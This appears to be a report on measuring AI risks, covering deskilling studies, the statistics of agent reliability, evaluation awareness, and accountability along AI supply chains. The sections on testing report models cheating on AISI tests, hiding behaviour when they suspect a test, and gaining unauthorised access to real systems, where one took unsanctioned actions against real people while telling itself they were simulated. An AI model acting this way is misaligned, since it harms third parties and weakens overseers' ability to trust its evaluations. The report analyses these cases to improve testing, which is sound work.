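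Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but the follow-up reached only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. Equalizing these rates would mean removing about one in seven of the people who remained in the two-week group. If those people were the least lonely, and scores follow a normal curve, removing them would raise the group's average loneliness by about 0.26 standard deviations, more than the entire 0.16 difference. This worst case is unlikely, but the follow-up is clearly weaker evidence than the result from the two weeks themselves.

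### Loss of skill

Studies of loneliness depend on what participants report, but researchers can measure skill more directly by taking the AI away and seeing how well people perform.

The best-known study of this kind comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The Hospitalist reports that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

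Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the season may have mattered, or detection may already have been falling. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A comparison with centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped separate its effect from these other changes. If detection there had fallen by two points over the same months, AI would probably account for only four points of the six-point drop in the Polish centres.

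*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-validated measure than the one used in the Polish study.

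| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The apparent lasting gain in the inexperienced doctors' 36.3% disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

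Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. The Polish situation is the relevant one for a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors will work without help only when the system fails.

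The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% drop in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A control group of trainees who never used AI would have shown how much such doctors improve without it.

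### A trial of the purchasing agent

The software company could use these lessons to find out whether its customers' buyers lose the ability to negotiate. It would recruit new customers with two buyers each and randomly choose half the firms to receive the agent at once, while the others wait eight months. It would randomise firms rather than individual buyers because two buyers in one office will share the agent's work whatever their assignment. The waiting firms would show how much buyers' skills change for other reasons, such as a shortage that makes every supplier harder to bargain with.

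Each buyer negotiates without AI against a trained actor who plays a supplier, before the start and after three and six months. The company also adds a few overpriced quotations to the orders that buyers approve and counts how many they catch. After the six-month test, the firms with the agent switch it off for a month, and then their buyers take the test again. The six-month test corresponds to the Polish study and the final test to the Norwegian one, so the company can see whether a loss occurs and whether it lasts. As with the simulated market, the company should choose the main measure in advance, such as the price agreed with the actor.

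To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.4 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 98 buyers per group. Two buyers in one firm tend to resemble each other, which might raise this to 118 buyers, or 59 firms, per group. If a quarter drop out, the company has to recruit 79 firms per group, or about 160 in total, which is a lot for a company with 200 customers. If buyers' scores on the test before the start have a correlation of 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the total, to about 80 firms.

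Dropout could still bias the result. Firms whose buyers are struggling may be the first to stop using the agent, and if the company leaves those firms out of the analysis, the results will make buyers seem to be doing better than they are. The company should keep every firm in its original group for the analysis, pay buyers to take the final test even if they have stopped using the agent or changed jobs, and report dropout separately for each group.

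The underlying model may change during the trial. The company should keep the same version for as long as the developer offers it, and stagger the starting dates over several months so that an update reaches firms at different stages of the trial. If buyers' scores fall at every firm in the same calendar month, the update is a likely cause, whereas a fall in each firm's fourth month of use points to lack of practice. The company can also run the same simulated conversations on the old and new versions to see how the agent's behaviour has changed.

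With staggered starts, the trial will take about a year, and by then the company will probably be selling a newer agent. The result should still be useful if buyers lose skill through lack of practice, since a better agent would leave them even less to do. The company could add a third group of firms in which buyers keep negotiating with a few suppliers themselves. If those buyers keep their skills, the company can recommend this practice as a remedy.

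## Judging what a test result proves about real use

Suppose a new version of the purchasing agent completes 300 simulated purchases without a serious error. The software company wants to know how many of its customers' 100,000 purchases a year will go wrong.

### What a clean record allows

If the agent fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,000 failures in 100,000 purchases.

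The true number could also be close to zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound only to about 1.6%, so a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. To rule out more than ten failures a year, the company would need 30,000 clean runs and would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

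The company could manage with fewer tests if each one gave more information. Testers usually record only whether a prompt produced a harmful reply, but a prompt that the model refuses the first time may still produce one once in ten thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. They calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, or sent the same prompt at least 100 times and counted the harmful replies.

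Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger sample will contain worse ones. The method takes the ten prompts in a small sample most likely to draw a harmful reply, fits a line to how their probabilities rise (on a suitable scale), and extends the line to a larger sample. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of drawing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The tenfold larger sample cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent is about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (a 0.2% chance) and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 (a 1.7% chance). A tester who saw no harmful reply to 1,000 prompts would still have reason to expect one in a larger sample.

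Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the worst prompt about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters of the time for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

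An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten, predicting three wrong payments instead of thirty, is precise enough for deciding whether the agent needs another safeguard, but not for setting an insurance premium. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They drew the small and large samples from the same source, a condition that would not hold in real use if fraudsters changed their wording after each failure.

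Repeating long runs costs more than repeating prompts. If the company tests 1,000 forged notices 100 times each, and each test takes five steps at €0.10 each, it will spend €50,000. It could save much of this by stopping early on notices that are clearly not among the worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

METR's 50% time horizon raises a similar problem, because nobody would hand over payments on even odds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple conversion. In this model, the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

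S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 25% chance of completing an 80-hour task. It reaches 80% success on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

On METR's original 170 tasks, this curve fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 0.25, within the margin of error. The curve did not fit human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies only 6% success at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. People may be better than AI models at repairing their own mistakes,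 though Ord notes that averaging over people of different skill could produce the same pattern.

By 2026 the constant rate looked doubtful for agents too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes later analyses by Fergus Hamilton and by Ord himself, who concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton measured this with a shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant rate and lower for a falling one, and found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the choice matters most at high reliability:

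| Failure rate during the task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 25% |
| Falling slightly (shape 0.9) | 11 hours | 22 minutes | 27% |
| Falling steeply (shape 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 35% |

A falling rate helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones, because more of the failures come early.

Zhao objects that a horizon curve can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It will complete 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 47% success at ten hours would mean only 22% at twenty. The failure rate therefore appears to fall over time, even though it is constant within every task.

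Zhao examined how often repeated runs of the same task agree and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate, as would happen if errors compounded. But the result depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify, and in METR's newer data it also depends on which human task times the analysis uses. Another possible explanation for a rising rate is that as tasks get longer, their difficulty increases faster for agents than for people.

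None of these curves can replace direct measurement at 99% reliability. The 3/*n* rule helps explain why METR would need about 300 tasks in each band of length, since 300 successes without a failure would only just support a failure rate below 1%. The tasks must also be varied, or the suite may contain none of the kind the agent fails. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Six successes out of six would still have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, and a developer could have raised its score in that band by training on such contests.

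### Repeating the same test

Writing a new scenario takes longer than rerunning an old one, so the company's 300 clean runs may be 30 scenarios run ten times each. Runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

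Statisticians allow for correlation between runs of the same scenario by calculating an effective number of runs, *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per scenario and ρ is the correlation. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 5.5%. If runs of the same scenario always end the same way, the 300 runs count as 30 and the bound is about 10%. Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs.

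Different scenarios can share a fault in the environment. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents in a simulated company network whose configuration accidentally gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. More runs in the same network would not show how much this helped the agents. AISI would have to fix the fault and rerun the test, or build a second network.

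### What differs in use

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. AISI's network, like its earlier cyber ranges, had no staff defending it, so the test may overstate the danger. It also lacked the real users and cloud services that most organisations have. But AISI warned that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the agent's results, so the test may instead understate the danger.

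The token budget can greatly affect a test result. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI's time horizons for cybersecurity tasks apply to agents limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Even with this limit, two models succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon. Readers need to know the token limit to understand what such a horizon measures.

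Shortcuts can also inflate a score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI tests, five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, for instance by searching online for the answer. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor could have missed some cases. If a tester counts rule-breaking runs as successes, the score will overstate what the model can do when no answer is available online.

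Test results also depend on the mix of tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen than for software and research. Smaller differences between tasks within one job can matter too. Suppose the purchasing agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of routine purchases and 5% of those where the supplier disputes the terms. If a tenth of the test purchases involve a dispute, the overall error rate is about 0.6%. A customer whose suppliers dispute 40% of its purchases during a shortage will see a rate of about 2.1%. If the company publishes the two rates separately, each customer can calculate its own overall rate.

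### Benchmarks and records of real work

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because the tasks, tools and budgets are the ones people use. In its September 2026 study of researchers' tasks, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Google DeepMind published similar results with its Gemini Argon model, though for only one period.

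At 80% success, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The benchmark-based horizons are extrapolated using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's general index of capability. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, so an error of a few points would explain little of it. Differences in how fast people complete the tasks could explain more. If specialists at OpenAI and Google really are ten times faster than the people METR timed, the gaps shrink to about three and four times.

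The way success changes with task length in real work suggests another cause. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. If those tasks averaged three hours and the failure rate were constant, the agents would complete 21% of six-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes. They actually completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, which is more than this predicts, but Naam estimates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of 16 minutes.

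Ord's model fits this work poorly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer but is already low on short ones. A mixture of easy and hard kinds of work, like OpenAI's, would produce this pattern. In such a company, the kind of task may be a better predictor of an agent's success than the task's length.

Success rates measured on real work can mislead too. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks with 28 successes, 32 failures and 40 unclear outcomes, the reported rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI reports that they are giving agents longer and higher-level work than before. The success rate could therefore stay flat even if the agents improved.

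Human help also complicates the comparison. In the six months before OpenAI's September study, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent works back and forth with a person. To predict what its agent will finish unaided, the software company would do better to count its own customers' purchases, separating those the agent completed alone from those that needed a human buyer's help.

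### When a model suspects a test

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from Siren, a test that tempts models to use resources outside the environment they are allowed to work in. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios and that Mythos 5.2 did so in at most 1.6%. The scenarios used deliberately weak environments without the safeguards of released products, so neither figure estimates how often the models would do this in everyday use. The drop looks like progress, but it would be less reassuring if the newer model had just become better at recognising a test.

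Models now commonly recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own audit found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness had shaped a real choice. But cheema found little or no estimate from Anthropic of whether this made the model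 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell in which direction to correct the safety results.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, even though one might expect them to behave better when they think someone is checking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what the model thinks the test is for helps explain the difference. One possibility is that a model treats a warning in a test as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in production.

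Evaluation awareness can also make a clean test record weaker evidence. Suppose a model makes no serious error in 1,000 runs but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. Only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%. The other 960 are good evidence about real use only if suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, or if the model is just as suspicious in real use.

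More realistic tests help, but they may not stay realistic for long. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has new models continue from the same point, while another model simulates the responses of any tools. An inconsistent tool response can still reveal to the model being tested that the tools are simulated. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The software company should therefore measure how evaluation awareness changes its agent's behaviour, as well as trying to prevent it. It could run the pump breakdown test with crude scripted suppliers and again with emails modelled on real ones, and compare how often the agent splits the order.

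### When a model takes a real system for a simulated one

A model can also make the opposite mistake, with worse consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

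CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* quotes Anthropic's two explanations, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which tried eight times to quit an impossible task, but the faulty setup kept it running. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning covered the possibility that the system it attacked had an unrelated owner. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79% of its answers described the system as built for the exercise, and the other 21% described it as a real machine that was still part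 of the exercise.

The false instructions are a partial excuse, since the models had some reason to believe them. But it is much worse for an agent to mistake a real system for a simulation, which can harm strangers, than to make the opposite mistake, which may lose it some marks.

A separate incident at AISI weakens the excuse that the model believed it was in a simulation. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked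 directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Testing newer models on more and less convincing versions of the scenario could help settle this. If they behave worse in the more convincing versions, awareness of the test probably explains some of the improvement.

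Anthropic's first search for similar cases, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although a scan that missed half of all such cases would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The four incidents all came from tests built by one outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how often the same mistake would happen elsewhere.

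### Questions to ask about a reported result

A manufacturer that reads "no serious errors in 300 tests" in a sales brochure can ask the software company:

1. How many different scenarios did the 300 tests cover, and what failure rate does that number still allow?
2. How many errors would that rate mean at our volume of purchases?
3. Did the tests use the model, scaffold, memory setup and token limit that we will get?
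4. How often did the tests include the situations we find difficult, such as disputes and shortages?
5. Did anyone help the agent, and did those runs count as successes?
6. Which runs did you leave out, and what would the result be if they had all been failures?
7. How often did the agent suspect a test, and did it behave differently when it did?
8. What do the records of customers who already use this version show?

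## Tracing risks from model developers to firms and people downstream

The software company could answer all eight questions honestly and still be wrong about its agent, because other firms made much of it. Suppose the newest version runs on a copy of the frontier developer's model that a specialist firm has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples, here old quotations and purchase orders). A cloud host runs the model on its computers. Each of these firms can change how the agent behaves but sees only part of the result.

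### Who can change what, and who can see it

| Party | Can change | Can observe | Is seldom told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, updates and withdrawal dates | Its own tests and some records of use | What the agent buys, and within what limits |
| Fine-tuning firm | How the model handles purchasing documents | Its training examples and test scores | What the developer trained the model on; which products use the result |
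| Cloud host | The computers and software that run the model | Traffic and outages | What the requests are for |
| Software company | The scaffold, instructions and memory | Logs that customers agree to share | What changed in a new version of the model |
| Manufacturer | Spending limits, approved suppliers, staff checks | Orders, payments and deliveries | Which model it is using, and what nobody tested |
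| Suppliers | Quotations and their own sales agents | Which quotations succeed | Why the others failed |
| Workshop staff and others affected | Almost nothing | A part that breaks | That an agent chose it |

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a firm can see along a supply chain its accountability horizon. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The purchasing model passes from the developer to the fine-tuning firm, the software company, the manufacturer and finally the workshop. If each of them can see two steps in either direction, only the software company can see both ends. An investigation should probably start there, although the software company can know who the developer is without knowing how the developer trained the model.

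*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request) and can see only the part it wrote. The software company might write "ask when in doubt" without knowing that the fine-tuning firm's service adds "avoid unnecessary questions".

Assessing a risk requires knowing how a system was made and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no organisation knows enough about both, which makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". This fairly describes harms that depend on a combination that didn't exist until the product was in use. But it is too pessimistic for much of what the purchasing agent does, since the software company can test the finished product without seeing the training data.

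### A harm that every party's tests miss

The workshop needs a hose that can withstand 150 bar. To save tokens, the software company's scaffold removes table headings, which usually contain the units, so the agent asks suppliers for a hose rated "at least 150". An American supplier's sales agent reads this as pounds per square inch (psi) and offers a hose rated at 250 psi, or about 17 bar. The scaffold removes the heading from this quotation too. The developer's original model would have asked a human about the missing unit. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of quotations in bar, so it assumes bar and places the order, and the hose bursts beside a mechanic.

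Everyone had tested their own part. The developer had checked that its model asks about missing units. The fine-tuning firm had tested its version on more documents from the same archive, all of them in bar. The software company had tried the shortened tables with the original model, which asked a human. It had then tried the fine-tuned model in a simulated market where every supplier used bar. The manufacturer's trial involved only European suppliers. The American supplier had described its hose correctly. The accident could only happen with the shortened tables, a model that guesses and a supplier that uses psi, and nobody had tested all three together.

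*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks of this kind, which come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and may not appear until a customer starts using the product. It also suggests that firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. In this case, the fine-tuning firm might have prevented the accident with one sentence about the units in its archive.

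### What passes from one firm to the next

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied how information degrades along a chain. Their example is a hiring tool that relies on other firms' software to process applications. If a rejected applicant asks why, the employer has to combine explanations from firms whose models it cannot inspect. Hopkins and colleagues prove that in a simple chain, the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For instance, if each step multiplied the error by 1.5, four steps would multiply it by about five, not counting the new errors each step adds.

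In their simulations with small neural networks, longer chains made the combined explanation less like one calculated with access to every model. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The data were artificial and the result covers one family of explanation methods, so it does not show how misleading a real hiring tool would be. An employer could avoid the problem by querying the other firms' models hundreds or thousands of times, but that would multiply its costs.

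In a second set of experiments, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a firm can undo a choice made earlier in the chain. They trained more than 10,000 models to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Some of the original models were trained with a penalty for treating pictures differently according to the background, a simple fairness constraint. Each model was then fine-tuned with a penalty of its own. Fine-tuning could undo the original constraint, but the stronger that constraint was, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness the fine-tuned models could reach. The fine-tuning penalty made less difference than the original one.

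The researchers retrained only the last layer of each model, which limited how much the model could change, and fuller retraining might have recovered more. Still, a software company that discovers an inherited fault may only be able to replace it with another fault or change supplier.

Openly shared models leave a public record. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them, and drew family trees linking each model to the models it was built from. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and the new licences tended to be less restrictive. Gemma's licence, for example, bans some uses and requires developers to pass its terms on, but models derived from Gemma often have licences without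 those terms.

Derived models also had shorter model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. Derived models also listed fewer languages, usually shifting towards English, so a manufacturer with Polish suppliers cannot assume that a derived model still supports Polish because the original did.

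A short model card can be adequate if it links to a good one. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models, not their behaviour. Even when a family tree shows where a model came from, a buyer has to test the model to find out what it inherited.

### Dependency maps and bills of materials

Outside open repositories, assessors have to reconstruct the chain from other evidence. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues' *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) started from 36 model developers and collected more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model extracted the relationships described in these documents to produce a map of about 9,700 organisations. According to one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A firm that chose IBM may therefore sometimes depend on OpenAI.

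The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and fully verified 45. Four sources could no longer be checked, and one relationship had the wrong status. Missing relationships are a bigger problem. About 80% of the relationships found appeared in only one document in a given month, so the search probably missed many others. Private deals are also absent.

The map also shows that a tenth of companies hold about 80% of the ties between companies. This probably reflects real concentration, but the search began with large developers, which makes them look more central. The figure also counts reported relationships, not how much money is involved or how much companies depend on each other. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would show even more concentration.

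The manufacturer and its software supplier are unlikely to appear on such a map, so they need a private one, called an AI bill of materials. It lists everything that went into a product: each model and its version, the fine-tuning data, the system prompts, the scaffold, the outside services and the licences. Each entry should also record the supplier, the tests that covered that exact version and who must give notice when it changes.

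A bill of materials is most useful when something has already gone wrong. If the developer announces a fault in one version of its model, the manufacturer can check within minutes whether it is affected. The list might also have helped before the hose burst, by showing that the tests of the shortened tables used an older model, but it would not have revealed the interaction. Listing the ingredients of a fine-tuned model also doesn't make them removable. Hopkins and colleagues compare such models to a blended soup rather than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when taken apart.

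How much a bill of materials can contain depends on what suppliers disclose. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use model cards and similar documents unevenly.

### Retesting, contracts and samples of use

Every change in the list is a reason to test again, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose the software company supports three versions of the model, four of the scaffold and five styles of quotation, for a total of 60 combinations. With 20 well-chosen tests, it can cover every pair of components. But the hose accident needed three particular components together, and 20 tests have only about a one in three chance of including that combination.

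The company can improve on this by starting with the behaviour that other parts rely on, which it can identify from the assumptions in its risk register. One such assumption is that the agent asks about missing units. The company can also send the hosted model the same hundred prompts every night and look for a shift in the answers, to catch unannounced changes.

A good contract would require the fine-tuning firm to describe its training examples, disclose known failures, give notice of new versions and keep the old version available while customers retest. It would also require the firm to demand the same from its own suppliers, since otherwise customers would get this information only about the firm's own work.

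The obstacle is that smaller customers have little bargaining power. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers of AI services give these customers standard contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. A software company with 200 customers can probably negotiate with a small fine-tuning firm but not with a frontier developer. Developers also need information from firms downstream. Cobbe and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, though these checks would reveal only the next step or two down the chain.

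Firms can also sample what happens downstream. The software company might pick 20 of its 200 customers at random and, with their permission, examine 50 purchases from each. If only four of the 200 customers buy from suppliers that use psi, the sample has a 35% chance of including any of them. Examining more purchases from the same 20 customers would not raise that chance. The company would do better to group customers by the countries they buy from, the products they buy and the limits they set, and sample from every group.

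### Who has which duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act separates duties for models from duties for the systems that firms build with them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when a firm builds another developer's general-purpose model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the firm takes on the duties for the product. The developer must also give those firms enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.

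A firm that modifies a model can become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

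The new provider's duties, which include documentation and a summary of the added training data, normally cover only its modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a firm that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The firm that fine-tuned the purchasing model used far less computation than the threshold, even though its fine-tuning removed the behavior that would have prevented the accident. If it used 50,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, it trained on 100 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For a model with 100 billion parameters, the total is 6 × 10^19 operations. The threshold, a third of 10^25, is more than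 50,000 times higher.

A computing threshold is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small firms from duties designed for large developers. But it measures the amount of computing used in training, and a little training can change an important behaviour. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a "significant change" as something to assess case by case, which leaves some room for judgement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less, stating that firms that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold.

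The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not buying hoses. The Act may therefore give nobody a specific duty to test the whole purchasing chain, although product liability and contract law could still make someone pay for the accident.

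### When many firms fail together

The harm described so far passes down one chain. Firms that build products on the same model can also fail together, as the sales agents did when they all misread one order form. Suppose 20 firms each handle a case wrongly 2% of the time.

| | Failures independent | Failures identical |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms that fail on a case | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 33% | 2% |
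| Chance that all 20 fail | About 1 in 10^34 | 2% |

An assessor who looks only at each firm's error rate, or at the average number of failures, cannot tell whether firms fail separately or together. Sharing a model makes it less likely that at least one firm will get a given case wrong, but leaves no alternative when the model fails. This matters most where one firm can replace another. If the agent of one of 20 manufacturers wrongly rejects a small supplier, the supplier can sell to the other 19, unless their agents all reject it for the same reason.

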